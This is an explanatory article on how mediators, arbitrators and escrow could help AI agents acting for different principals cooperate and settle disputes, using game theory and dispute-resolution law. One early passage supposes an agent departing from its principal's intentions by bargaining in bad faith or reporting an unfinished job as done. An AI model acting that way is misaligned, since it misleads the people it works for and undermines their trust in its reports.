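# Mediators, Arbitration and Dispute Resolution Between AI Agents

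## What a third party can do for agents with different goals

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as buying, negotiating or delivering work, with little supervision. Two agents acting for different people or firms may fail to cooperate even when both sides would gain, or may disagree afterwards about what one of them promised or delivered. People have long used third parties such as brokers, trading platforms, mediators and arbitrators for both problems, and researchers and companies are now working out how third parties could serve AI agents. The subject draws on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on the law of dispute resolution.

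### Agents and their principals

Unlike an ordinary program, an agent runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes how a language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model observes the result and plans again. The person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts is its principal. The term comes from the law of agency, which governs human representatives, and it fits AI systems loosely. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, argue that computer scientists have neglected two central parts of that law, an agent's loyalty to its principal and its dealings with outsiders.

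Agents already deal with other people and businesses on their users' behalf. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists products that phone a company to dispute a bill, call small businesses for prices, and book restaurant tables. In corporate purchasing, agents from the firm Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within limits Walmart sets. Reid and colleagues report that people still negotiated for the suppliers in mid-2026, but expect both sides to use agents soon. Much of the work on third parties for agents therefore proposes designs that are not yet in use.

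In a hypothetical dispute, a retailer's agent orders a dataset of 20,000 customer reviews from a data firm's agent for $800, to be delivered within three days. Each review must be "accurately labelled" with the product fault it describes. The file arrives on time, complete and in the right format, but the buyer's agent checks 200 rows and judges 24 labels wrong. The seller's agent replies that it took "accurately" to mean that at least two of its three labelling models agreed, which they did on every row. The buyer's agent asks for a refund, and the seller's agent asks for payment.

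Here the agents gave one word two meanings. Reid and colleagues point out that structured messages do not prevent this, because a field such as "deadline" can mean different things in two organisations, and nobody notices while each agent acts on its own reading. Incentives also cause conflict, since the seller saves money by labelling cheaply and the buyer by finding fault with good work. An agent may also depart from its principal's intentions. A firm committed to fair dealing may find that its agent has bargained in bad faith or reported an unfinished job as done. Whatever the cause, neither side can undo the exchange alone once the file or the money has been sent.

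If both agents belonged to one company, a manager could settle a conflict between them by giving an order. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents, addresses "multi-principal" sessions, in which at least two independent principals have agents and none has authority over the others' agents. These principals have to resolve a conflict by reaching an agreement, applying a policy they settled beforehand, or going to an arbiter they accept. Otherwise, each can insist that its own agent acted correctly, and the conflict may go unresolved.

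### The prisoner's dilemma

Some failures happen without any misunderstanding. Suppose the seller can label carefully or cheaply, and the buyer can pay in full or invent a pretext for paying less. Each must commit before it can check what the other has done. Careful work and full payment count as cooperating, and the alternatives count as defecting. Game theorists describe this situation as a game, which consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player in every outcome. A payoff is a number for how much the outcome is worth to that player.

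Let each side start from a payoff of 1, and let cooperating cost a player 1 while giving the other player 2. The result is the prisoner's dilemma, with the seller's payoff written first:

| | Buyer cooperates | Buyer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Seller defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the buyer cooperates, the seller gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the buyer defects, the seller gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 either way, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does. The same is true for the buyer, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. A game is a social dilemma if each player gains by defecting but all do better when all cooperate.

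Most games have no dominant strategy, and for these the standard tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single player gains by changing its own. Write sᵢ for player i's strategy, s₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative s′ᵢ,

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Mutual defection passes this test because a player who switches alone falls from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation fails it because a player who switches alone rises from 2 to 3. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of this game. Equilibria are stable outcomes, but not necessarily good ones.

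AI agents do behave this way, at least when told to maximise their own points. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models that instruction and had them play the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, along with three other social dilemmas. The newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, nearly always defected when they played a game once with no outside help. Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

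The instruction matters here, because the experiment does not show that an agent told to be generous would defect. But a firm that gave its agent this instruction would collect 0 whenever the agent met a selfish one. Tewolde and colleagues similarly point out that training or prompting models to be kinder works only if users and developers choose to do it. That is a reason to look for ways to change the game instead of the agents.

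### Four powers

A third party may recommend an action, act for those who delegate to it, help the parties settle a dispute, or decide the dispute for them. Each power requires different information and a different kind of consent, and draws its force from a different source.

| Power | When | What the third party must know | What the parties consent to | What gives the result force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
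| Recommend | Before the agents move | The possible actions and their payoffs | Receiving advice | Each agent's own interest |
| Act | When the agents would move | The same, and who has delegated | Handing over the move | Control of the delegated action |
| Help settle | After a dispute arises | What each side wants and would accept | Talking, and later the terms | The signed settlement |
| Decide | After a dispute arises | What the parties agreed, and evidence of what happened | Accepting the decision, whatever it is | Courts, or money in escrow |

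Recommending an action requires the least of the parties, but it achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. If a third party advises both sides to cooperate and the buyer believes the seller will do so with probability p, the buyer expects 2p from cooperating and 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p from defecting. Following the advice therefore leaves the buyer 1 worse off, however much it trusts the seller. Advice can help when the agents have no reason to work against each other and lack only a common signal, as when two delivery agents need the same loading bay and each cares only that they do not arrive together. If every agent does best by following its private recommendation, the pattern of recommendations is a correlated equilibrium.

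A third party that makes the moves itself does not depend on the players' obedience. It can cooperate for both players when both have delegated, and defect for a player who has delegated alone, so delegating never exposes anyone to the payoff of 0. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, place this arrangement between anarchy and central planning, since any player may still keep its own move. The third party needs real control over what it plays. In the dataset sale, a marketplace would have to run the labelling and hold the buyer's payment, not just carry messages between the two agents.

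Once the file has arrived and the parties are in dispute, a third party can no longer recommend a move or make one for them. It can still help end the dispute, and the parties can either keep control of the outcome or hand it over. In mediation, as lawyers use the word, they keep it. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a United Nations treaty, defines the mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution". Morris-Sharma (2025), who chaired the negotiations, stresses in *The Singapore Convention on Mediation* that mediation depends more on the parties' interests than on their legal rights, and that the solution need not be financial. The retailer may need correct labels by Monday far more than it needs $800 back. The data firm could relabel the worst rows over the weekend and discount the next order. A mediator can find such a deal only if each side reveals what it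 cares about, and either side can refuse the terms. If both accept, they have a binding agreement, and in international commercial disputes the Convention lets a party rely on it directly before the courts of member states.

In arbitration, the parties consent earlier, before they know the outcome. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes it as a procedure in which the parties agree to submit a dispute to one or more arbitrators, who make a binding decision. The agreement is usually a clause in the original contract, written before any dispute arises, and neither party can then withdraw on its own. The arbitrator doesn't need to know the retailer's private priorities but does need the order, the file and any evidence of how the seller made the labels. Because the loser may dislike the decision, something outside the parties has to carry it out. That may be a court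 or an escrow arrangement, in which a third party or a program holds money until stated conditions are met or a ruling arrives. If the $800 is in escrow, the arbitrator can award it to the seller, return it to the buyer or split it between them.

An arbitrator decides after the agents have acted, but the prospect of its decision can change how they act in the first place. A seller has less to gain from careless labelling if it expects to lose its payment as a result, provided that the arbitrator can tell careless labels from good ones.

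### Two meanings of "mediator"

Game theorists and lawyers use the word "mediator" differently. In game theory, a mediator recommends actions to agents or plays for them, before anything has gone wrong. In law, a mediator helps people who are already in dispute reach their own agreement. The ambiguity matters more now that both fields write about AI agents. Tewolde and colleagues report that "mediation" raised cooperation among language models, meaning that the models could delegate their move to a third party. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), a draft technical standard that expired in April 2026, uses the word for a non-binding process in which a neutral human or AI helps the parties agree. Success with mediation in the game-theoretic sense is no evidence that an AI system could mediate a dispute.

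The word therefore needs a qualifier:

- A **recommending mediator** privately suggests an action to each player and cannot enforce it.
- An **acting mediator** plays on behalf of those players, and only those, who delegate to it.
- A **settlement mediator** helps parties to a dispute reach their own agreement and cannot impose one.
- An **arbitrator** gives a decision that the parties agreed in advance to accept.

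Two other devices support cooperation and are easy to confuse with these. Under a contract, in the game-theoretic sense, players still choose their own moves, but some moves require payments. For example, if a lone defector must pay its victim 2, the defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1, the victim's rises from 0 to 2, and cooperating becomes the dominant strategy. A reputation system also lets players choose their own moves, but it shows their past conduct to future partners, so a player that defects now may lose business later.

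### What the dataset dispute turns on

Software can settle some disputes without anyone's judgment, but even good records would not settle them all. Suppose both agents in the sale of the reviews kept signed, tamper-evident logs. The logs prove that the seller's agent ran three models, when it sent the file, and that nobody has altered the file since. The retailer disputes none of this. It complains that the labels are bad, which the logs can neither prove nor disprove.

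*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol for disputes between agents, builds on this distinction. Code checks for a broken signature, an expired authorisation or an agent that exceeded its stated mandate, while arbitrators handle complaints that code cannot resolve by itself: that the work is poor, that the order was ambiguous, or that a delivery matched the order but was unfit for the buyer's purpose. Stone says that about 40% of cases on Kleros, a decentralised arbitration service, centre on ambiguous specifications. The figure comes from a company promoting its own dispute system, though the dataset sale suggests that such cases arise easily.

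The remedy in Stone's draft is acceptance criteria, which are tests set before the transaction to decide whether the delivered work counts as performance. The retailer's order contained some. A program could check that the seller delivered 20,000 rows in the right format within three days, and the seller did. But the order also required the rows to be "accurately labelled" without saying how to test that. If it had required a named reviewer to agree with at least 95% of a random sample of 500 labels, the agents would have had much less to argue about, although paying the reviewer might not be worthwhile for an $800 order.

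Under Stone's rules, an agent may flag a problem, but only a principal or a delegate authorised by the principal may file a dispute. The parties are always the principals. In the dataset case, they are the retailer and the data firm, whose money is at stake.

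## Mediators that recommend actions

A mediator that recommends actions is effective only when following its advice serves each player's own interest. A traffic light works the same way. It shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each does best to obey because the other is obeying, even with no police officer watching. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, trace the theory to a 1974 article by the game theorist Robert Aumann.

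### Private advice in the game of Chicken

Suppose two delivery agents working for different firms want the same loading bay, and each can hold back or press ahead. If both hold back, they take turns and get 6 each. An agent that presses ahead while the other holds back gets 7 and leaves the other with 2. If both press ahead, they block the bay and get nothing. Game theorists call this game Chicken, and Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses the same payoffs. The first agent's payoff comes first:

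| | Second holds back | Second presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **First holds back** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **First presses ahead** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a mediator, the game has two Nash equilibria in which one agent presses ahead and the other holds back, but the agents have no way to settle which of them gets the 7. In a third equilibrium, both agents choose at random (a mixed strategy). If the other agent holds back with probability q, holding back gives an expected payoff of 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q, and pressing ahead gives 7q. An agent will choose at random only if these are equal, which happens at q = 2/3. Each agent then expects 14/3, or about 4.67, and one time in nine both press ahead and block the bay.

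A mediator can improve on this. It first announces that it will choose among the three outcomes that avoid a blockage, each with probability 1/3. It then draws one in secret and tells each agent only that agent's own part. The agents remain free to ignore the recommendation.

An agent told to "press ahead" knows that the other was told to "hold back", because the mediator never tells both to press ahead. If the other obeys, the agent gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. When an agent is told to "hold back", the other is equally likely to have received either message. If the other obeys, holding back gives an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and pressing ahead gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Each agent therefore does best to obey if it expects the other to obey. When both obey, each gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average.

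The mediator has to advise each agent privately. If both agents learned that the draw was "both hold back", each would press ahead to get 7 instead of 6. The mediator could safely toss a coin in public to decide which agent goes first, but each agent would then average only 4.5, less than they get by choosing at random.

### The obedience inequality

The same test works for any finite game. Write p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for the probability that the mediator recommends action aᵢ to player i and the actions a₋ᵢ to everyone else. The distribution p is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

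Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all the actions the mediator might have recommended to the others. The bracket is what player i gives up by playing bᵢ instead of aᵢ. Strictly speaking, a player should weigh each case by its probability given the recommendation the player has just heard, which means dividing p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) by the total probability of hearing aᵢ. Aumann points out that this total is the same on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. The unknown probabilities then appear only in sums, never multiplied together.

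That makes the best mediator easy to compute in a small game. In Chicken, let a be the probability that both agents hold back, b the probability of each outcome in which only one presses ahead, and c the probability of a blockage. Then a + 2b + c = 1, and each agent's expected payoff is 6a + 9b. An agent obeys "hold back" if 6a + 2b ≥ 7a, or 2b ≥ a. It obeys "press ahead" if 7b ≥ 6b + 2c, or b ≥ 2c. Maximising the expected payoff under these conditions is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

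Here the answer also has a short proof. Rewrite each agent's payoff as

6a + 9b = 5.25(a + 2b) + 0.75(a − 2b).

The last term cannot be positive because a ≤ 2b, and a + 2b cannot exceed 1, so no symmetric mediator can give each agent more than 5.25. Setting a = 1/2, b = 1/4 and c = 0 achieves this. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the same distribution and uses a linear program to confirm that its total of 10.5 is the maximum for any correlated equilibrium of this game, including those that favour one agent.

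With this mediator, however, an agent told to hold back expects 14/3 whether or not it obeys, so if the mediator is slightly wrong about the payoffs, the agent could press ahead. The uniform draw's expected payoff is 0.25 lower, but an agent told to hold back expects 4 if it obeys and 3.5 if it doesn't. A mediator unsure of the payoffs may reasonably prefer the uniform draw.

Larger games have more unknowns. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint outcomes, and thirty have more than a billion. Mitsche, Saad and Saia (2013), in *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game*, cite methods that find a correlated equilibrium for many games with compact descriptions in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's length. Finding the best equilibrium is harder.

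A mediator that doesn't know the payoffs can't write down the inequalities, but it can watch whether agents comply. In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026), a moderator repeatedly recommends actions and sees what the agents do. Agents in that model depart from a recommendation only for an action at least as good for them, so each departure reveals something about their payoffs. The moderator tries to keep its error low, where the error is the total amount the agents stood to gain by switching.

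### How much advice can help or harm

In the game of Chicken, the agents get a total of 9.33 in their best Nash equilibrium, 10.5 with the best mediator, and 12 if someone could force both to hold back. The mediator's advice therefore closes less than half of the gap between the best equilibrium and the forced outcome. Mitsche and colleagues use such comparisons to measure how much mediators help, and they describe a game in which advice helps far more.

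In their game, a large crowd decides whether to visit a bar that is unpleasant when nearly empty or overcrowded. Staying home costs each person 1. With one set of parameters, visiting costs 2.1 if nobody else comes, nothing if 90% come, and 1 if everyone comes. In the best Nash equilibrium, everyone has a cost of 1, because people keep coming until the bar is no better than home.

The best mediator usually invites a random 90% of people to the bar, but on one evening in twelve it invites nobody. If it always invited 90%, anyone left out would know that the bar was pleasant and would go anyway. Because the bar may instead be empty, going without an invitation has an expected cost of exactly 1, the same as staying home. People therefore follow the mediator's recommendations, and the average cost falls from 1 to 0.175.

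Obedience doesn't guarantee a good result. Mitsche and colleagues cite a result that players' losses in the worst correlated equilibrium can be twice those in the worst Nash equilibrium in a game with two players and two actions each, and that the ratio has no limit in larger games. The inequalities ensure only that no player gains by disobeying alone. Whoever runs the mediator chooses among the distributions that satisfy them, and may choose one that serves its own interests.

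Several mediators may also advise different people in the same place, as navigation apps do. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (2026) studies mediators that each try to cut the total travel cost of their own users. Drivers can ignore the advice, and the routes one app recommends change the congestion that other apps' users face. Whether drivers will follow an app's recommendations therefore depends on what the other apps recommend.

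### Why advice fails in the prisoner's dilemma

In the dataset sale, a player who obeys advice to cooperate always gets 1 less than they would by defecting, so the bracket in the obedience inequality is −1 and the sum is −1 times the probability that the mediator gives that advice. The inequality requires the sum to be at least zero, so that probability must be zero. The same argument holds for both players, so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection.

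The proof does not depend on these particular numbers. If one action is strictly worse than another in every case, no recommendations can make it worth playing, even if the mediator randomizes them or keeps them private. People find this hard to accept. In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to design recommendations for software players that followed a recommendation only when it was in their interest, and paid the volunteers more when the worse-off player did better. In the prisoner's dilemma, only 37% found the right design, which is always to recommend defection, and many kept recommending cooperation some of the time. In two versions of Chicken, over 90% found a design that the software would follow, but only 18% found the best one in one version and 30% in the other.

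Asking players to commit in advance helps in some games. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player decides whether to accept a recommendation before hearing it, and must then carry it out. Forges and Ray give a game with three actions per player in which ordinary advice can give each player a payoff of only 3. If players must accept or refuse the recommendation before seeing it, each does best to accept, and the payoff is 4. But where each of two players has only two actions, coarse correlated equilibria are the same as ordinary correlated equilibria, so this form of commitment can't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma either. A player that expects the other to be bound to cooperate refuses the recommendation and defects. A mediator that acts for the players removes that temptation by defecting in reply.

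A mediator can also change the game by adding payments to its recommendations, as in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), where the mediator doesn't know the players' payoffs. In the dataset sale, it would have to pay each side at least 1 to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. The minimum total of 2 equals the two sides' combined gain from cooperating, so an outside sponsor would need some other reason to value their cooperation.

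### Private information

So far the mediator has known what each agent wants. Suppose instead that half of the first agent's loads are urgent, and only that agent knows which. Going first with an urgent load is worth 12 to it instead of 7, and the other payoffs stay the same. Drawing uniformly from the three outcomes no longer works, because if the first agent has an urgent load and is told to hold back, it expects 4 from obeying and 6 from pressing ahead.

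The mediator can ask about the cargo before making its recommendations, but the agent may lie. Communication equilibrium, which the economists Françoise Forges and Roger Myerson each developed in 1986, adds reports to correlated equilibrium. Each player tells the mediator its type, meaning its private information, and the mediator then privately recommends an action to each player. The mediator's rule for choosing recommendations is an equilibrium if every player does best to report honestly and then obey when the others do the same.

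Let q be the probability of the other players' types given player i's own, and let μ(a | t) be the probability that the mediator recommends the joint action a after the reports t. For every true type tᵢ, every false report rᵢ, and every plan φ for turning the recommended action into another one,

Σ q(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) μ(a | tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) uᵢ(a, t) ≥ Σ q(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) μ(a | rᵢ, t₋ᵢ) uᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ, t),

where both sums run over the others' types and all joint actions. This is the one-player case of a definition in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023), which also covers groups that deviate together and shows when the players can replace the mediator by exchanging messages. If the report is true, the inequality is the obedience constraint. If φ changes nothing, it is the honesty constraint. The full inequality also rules out lying and then disobeying, and a rule can fail on that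 combination alone.

Suppose that when the first agent reports ordinary cargo, the mediator tells it to hold back and tells the second agent to hold back with probability 2/3. When the first agent reports urgent cargo, the mediator tosses a coin to decide which agent goes first. If the first agent has urgent cargo, it gets an average of (12 + 2)/2 = 7 by reporting honestly and obeying. It gets only 14/3 if it lies and then obeys, and it also gets less than 7 if it reports honestly and then disobeys. But if it lies and then presses ahead against the mediator's instruction, it gets 12 with probability 2/3, or 8 on average.

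The mediator can close this loophole by lowering the 2/3 to 1/2 and letting a reportedly urgent load go first only 40% of the time. Lying and pressing ahead then yields 6, the same as honesty. An agent with ordinary cargo gets 4 whether it tells the truth or claims to be urgent, and the second agent still does best to obey. But urgent cargo goes first less often than it would with a coin toss. Without payments, a mediator can keep reports honest only by choosing recommendations that leave agents nothing to gain from lying.

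### Games with several moves

Agents often act in turn, in which case the timing of advice matters. Forges and Ray present an example of Myerson's in which the first player chooses whether to stay out or enter. Staying out gives both players 3. If the first player enters, the two players choose at the same time between two actions each. Two of the four outcomes give both players nothing, one gives the first player 7 and the second 2, and one gives the first 2 and the second 7.

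A mediator can wait until the first player has entered and then toss a coin in public to choose between the two good outcomes. Each player expects 4.5, so the first player does better by entering than by staying out and taking 3. This would not work if the mediator had to give each player a complete plan before the game began. A first player that learned in advance that it would get 2 would stay out. It would enter only in the hope of getting 7, which leaves the second player with 2, so the second player could never expect more than 3.

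Mediators can release information at points between these extremes. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws a complete plan for everyone at the start but reveals each recommended move only when the player has to make it. In a communication equilibrium, players also send the mediator a new report at every stage. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) distinguishes six kinds of correlated equilibrium for such games. Three of them are coarse versions, in which a player decides whether to follow a recommendation before seeing it.

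The choice also affects computation. An agent facing ten yes-or-no decisions has 1,024 complete plans, and two such agents have more than a million pairs of plans. A linear program with one unknown per pair soon becomes unmanageable as decisions are added. Forges and Ray note that computer scientists have taken an interest in the extensive-form version, in which the mediator gives advice gradually, because it is comparatively well suited to computation and learning.

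### Mediators for large games

Thousands of drivers use a traffic app, and each driver's destination is private. The app could ask for the destinations, compute an equilibrium and send each driver a route. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) explains why drivers may not cooperate. A driver who gives a false destination or leaves the app might cause it to select a very different equilibrium, in which that driver has a faster route. This can happen even when one extra car hardly affects anyone's journey.

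Their solution comes from differential privacy, a technique for releasing statistics while revealing little about any individual. Under their variant, joint differential privacy, a player's report can freely affect that player's own recommendation but can hardly affect anyone else's. Let t and t′ be two lists of reports that differ only in player i's entry, and let M₋ᵢ be the recommendations to everyone else. For every set S of possible recommendations to the others,

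Pr[M₋ᵢ(t) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M₋ᵢ(t′) ∈ S] + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers. The app might achieve this by adding random noise to its count of cars on each road before it computes the routes.

A driver could gain from lying by changing what the other drivers do or by getting a better route for itself. The privacy condition limits the first gain. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a lie changes the probability of any pattern of traffic by at most 0.01, then it changes the driver's expected payoff through the others' behavior by at most 0.01. The second gain is also small, because an honest report already gets the driver a route close to the best one given the traffic. Reporting honestly and following the recommended route is therefore close to each driver's best choice, and the gap shrinks as the number of drivers grows.

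Kearns and colleagues prove this in two settings. A "strong" mediator can verify participants' private information, and it works in any game where each player has only a small effect on every other player's payoff. A "weak" mediator can't verify anything, and it works in congestion games, such as traffic, where a player's payoff depends on how many others choose the same option. Neither mediator needs to know how likely each type of player is, whereas the communication equilibria of Forges and Myerson require that knowledge.

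The equilibrium is only approximate, the designer can't choose which equilibrium the mediator selects, and Kearns and colleagues show that no practical computation can guarantee a high total payoff in general. The method also needs many agents. At the loading bay, the second agent's payoff from pressing ahead is 7 or 0 depending only on the first agent, so no useful mediator could keep the first agent's report from affecting its advice to the second.

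### Whether players obey

Even when a recommendation passes every test, obeying it is only one equilibrium. If each agent expects the other to ignore the mediator, both may as well ignore it. In the Chicken game above, an agent told to "press ahead" should obey only if it thinks the other is at least 2/3 likely to hold back. Aumann proved that players who share the same prior beliefs and each maximise their expected payoff will play a correlated equilibrium even without a mediator. The economist Faruk Gul objected that the shared beliefs themselves need explaining. A mediator can partly explain them by publishing its distribution, but it can't make players believe that others will follow its advice.

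Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tested this with people playing a version of Chicken. Their recommendations would have paid each player 31.1 on average if everyone had obeyed, against 20.4 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. People followed about 80% of the recommendations and earned more than the mixed equilibrium predicts, but less than full obedience would have given them. When the other player was a program that always obeyed, people followed the recommendations more often and the recommended equilibrium held. It also held when another person received the program's earnings, which suggests that people had disobeyed because they doubted the other player would obey, rather than because they cared how the money was divided.

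Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, asked whether people would follow any advice at all. In 16 sessions, 192 people played Chicken for 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without. Each person saw one of four kinds of advice and knew the probabilities used to generate it. In the table, "chance" is how often players would have matched the advice if they had ignored it and played the mixed Nash equilibrium.

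| Advice | Correlated equilibrium? | Payoff if both obey | Followed | Chance | Payoff earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 6.33 | 73.3% | 53.1% | 5.44 |
| Coin toss over who goes first | Yes | 6.00 | 67.2% | 50.0% | 5.65 |
| Bad | Yes | 4.80 | 54.1% | 48.3% | 5.18 |
| Too good to be stable | No | 6.80 | 59.9% | 58.0% | 5.35 |

People largely ignored advice that left them worse off than a Nash equilibrium, even though following it was rational for each player if the other did too. They also recognized the flaw in the advice in the last row, which usually told both players to hold back and so gave each an incentive to press ahead. For people to follow advice, it therefore had to be mathematically stable and also offer them some benefit.

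The gains were still small. People earned 5.39 points without recommendations and 5.44 with good ones, and Duffy and Feltovich found no significant difference in earnings among the four kinds of advice. With good advice, both players obeyed in only 53% of pairs. Given how often players obeyed, a player would have earned about half a point more by following either recommendation than by ignoring it, so many of those who disobeyed were making a mistake.

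Unequal payoffs can weaken obedience too. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, used advice that was fair on average but left one player with less than the other each time. People became less willing to follow it as the difference grew. A software agent might not share this reluctance, but its principal might object if it accepted the smaller payoff because a mediator recommended it.

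Apparently no one has published a test of whether language models obey private recommendations drawn from a correlated equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues tested a mediator that acts for the players, which doesn't measure obedience. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests models in one-shot games, including Chicken, but gives them no shared signal. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) comes closer mathematically by replacing the zero in the obedience inequality with a tolerance, so that a player may pass up a limited gain from deviating. It fits the tolerances to data that include 201,600 decisions by six GPT-5.x models, and the adjusted theory predicts play between language models better overall than a standard model of imperfect players who choose independently. But no mediator advised these language models, so the fitted tolerances don't measure how often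 they obey recommendations.

In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, Liu, Riemer and colleagues trained a controller by trial and error to mediate among language models and raise their total payoff. It learned to intervene where the models coordinated badly and to stay passive where they coordinated well without help. It beat the best hand-written mediator under the prompts that suited it best, but carried over poorly to other prompts. That would be a problem in an open marketplace, where each firm writes its own agent's instructions and the mediator may never see them.

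## Mediators that act for those who delegate

Brokers and network routers already work roughly like acting mediators. Monderer and Tennenholtz developed the general theory in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009), which they first presented in 2006.

The mediator publishes a rule before anyone moves. For every set S of players who might delegate, the rule specifies a joint action b(S), possibly random, for the members of S. Each player then either chooses one of its ordinary actions or sends a message authorizing the mediator to play for it. If S is the set of players who delegated, the mediator plays b(S) for them, assuming it keeps to its rule. It cannot fine a player who stays out, forbid an action or change a payoff.

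The players now face a new game, called the mediated game, in which each has one extra action. Let N be the set of all players and N∖i everyone except player i. The outcome b(N) is a mediated equilibrium if, for every player i and every action aᵢ,

uᵢ(b(N)) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, b(N∖i)).

When everyone else delegates, no player gains by choosing its own move instead. *Implementing the Wisdom of Waze* uses the same term for a weaker concept, an equilibrium in which drivers follow an app's recommendations.

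*Mediators in position auctions* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) cites a proof that, if everyone knows the payoffs, a mediator told only who has delegated can achieve every outcome that one receiving richer messages from the players can. The paper also distinguishes mediators from contracts that take effect only if everyone signs. A mediator still acts when only some players have delegated, and its actions in that case give the others their reason to delegate.

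### The prisoner's dilemma with a mediator

Suppose a marketplace acts for the two sides of the dataset sale, cooperating if both delegate and defecting for a side that delegates alone. The payoff table gains a row and a column, with the seller's payoff first:

| | Buyer cooperates | Buyer defects | Buyer delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Seller defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
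| **Seller delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the buyer cooperates or defects, the seller gets the same by delegating as by defecting. If the buyer delegates, the seller gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. Delegating therefore weakly dominates defecting, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. It also beats cooperating whatever the buyer does. The same is true for the buyer, so both can delegate and get 2.

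Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. A seller that is certain the buyer will defect gets 1 whether it defects or delegates, so it has no reason to switch. But if the buyer delegates with any probability p above zero, the seller gets p more on average by delegating than by defecting. This condition is much easier to meet than the one in Chicken, where an agent told to press ahead had to be at least 2/3 sure that the other would hold back.

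A fee makes the bad equilibrium harder to leave. If the fee for delegating is 0.1, the seller should delegate only if it thinks the buyer will delegate with probability above 0.1. If each agent expects the other not to delegate, each expects to lose by delegating.

The method extends to many other games. It works for any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium. If everyone delegates, the mediator produces the preferred outcome. Otherwise, it plays the equilibrium strategies for those who delegated. If only one player doesn't delegate, that player faces the others' equilibrium strategies and can get no more than its equilibrium payoff. Tewolde and colleagues state this result for mediators, repeated play, reputation and contracts.

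At the loading bay, for example, the mediator can make both agents hold back when both delegate, for a total payoff of 12, compared with 10.5 under the best recommendations. If only one agent delegates, the mediator holds back for it with probability 2/3 and presses ahead otherwise. The other agent then expects 14/3 whatever it does, which is less than the 6 it gets by delegating. But if the other agent presses ahead anyway, the agent that delegated gets 4/3 on average, less than the 2 it would have got by holding back. Delegating is an equilibrium here, but unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, it is not safe against every opponent.

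### When only some players delegate

With more than two players, the rule also has to cover groups that are neither everyone nor a single player. Tewolde and colleagues include a public-goods game in which each of three players can keep 1 or contribute it to a common pot. Each contribution pays 0.5 to every player, including the contributor. All three get 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, but keeping the money is always better for the individual. Three possible rules give these payoffs when the players who stay out keep their money:

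| Mediator's rule | Three delegate | Two delegate | One delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute for every delegator | 1.5 each | Delegators 1, outsider 2 | Delegator 0.5, outsiders 1.5 |
| Contribute if at least two delegate | 1.5 each | Delegators 1, outsider 2 | 1 each |
| Contribute only if all three delegate | 1.5 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The two more generous rules invite free-riding. A player who expects the other two to delegate gets 1.5 by joining them and 2 by staying out. If it stays out, the two delegators get 1 each, no more than they would have had without a mediator. Only the strictest rule makes it an equilibrium for all three to delegate, because under it a player who stays out gets 1 instead of 1.5.

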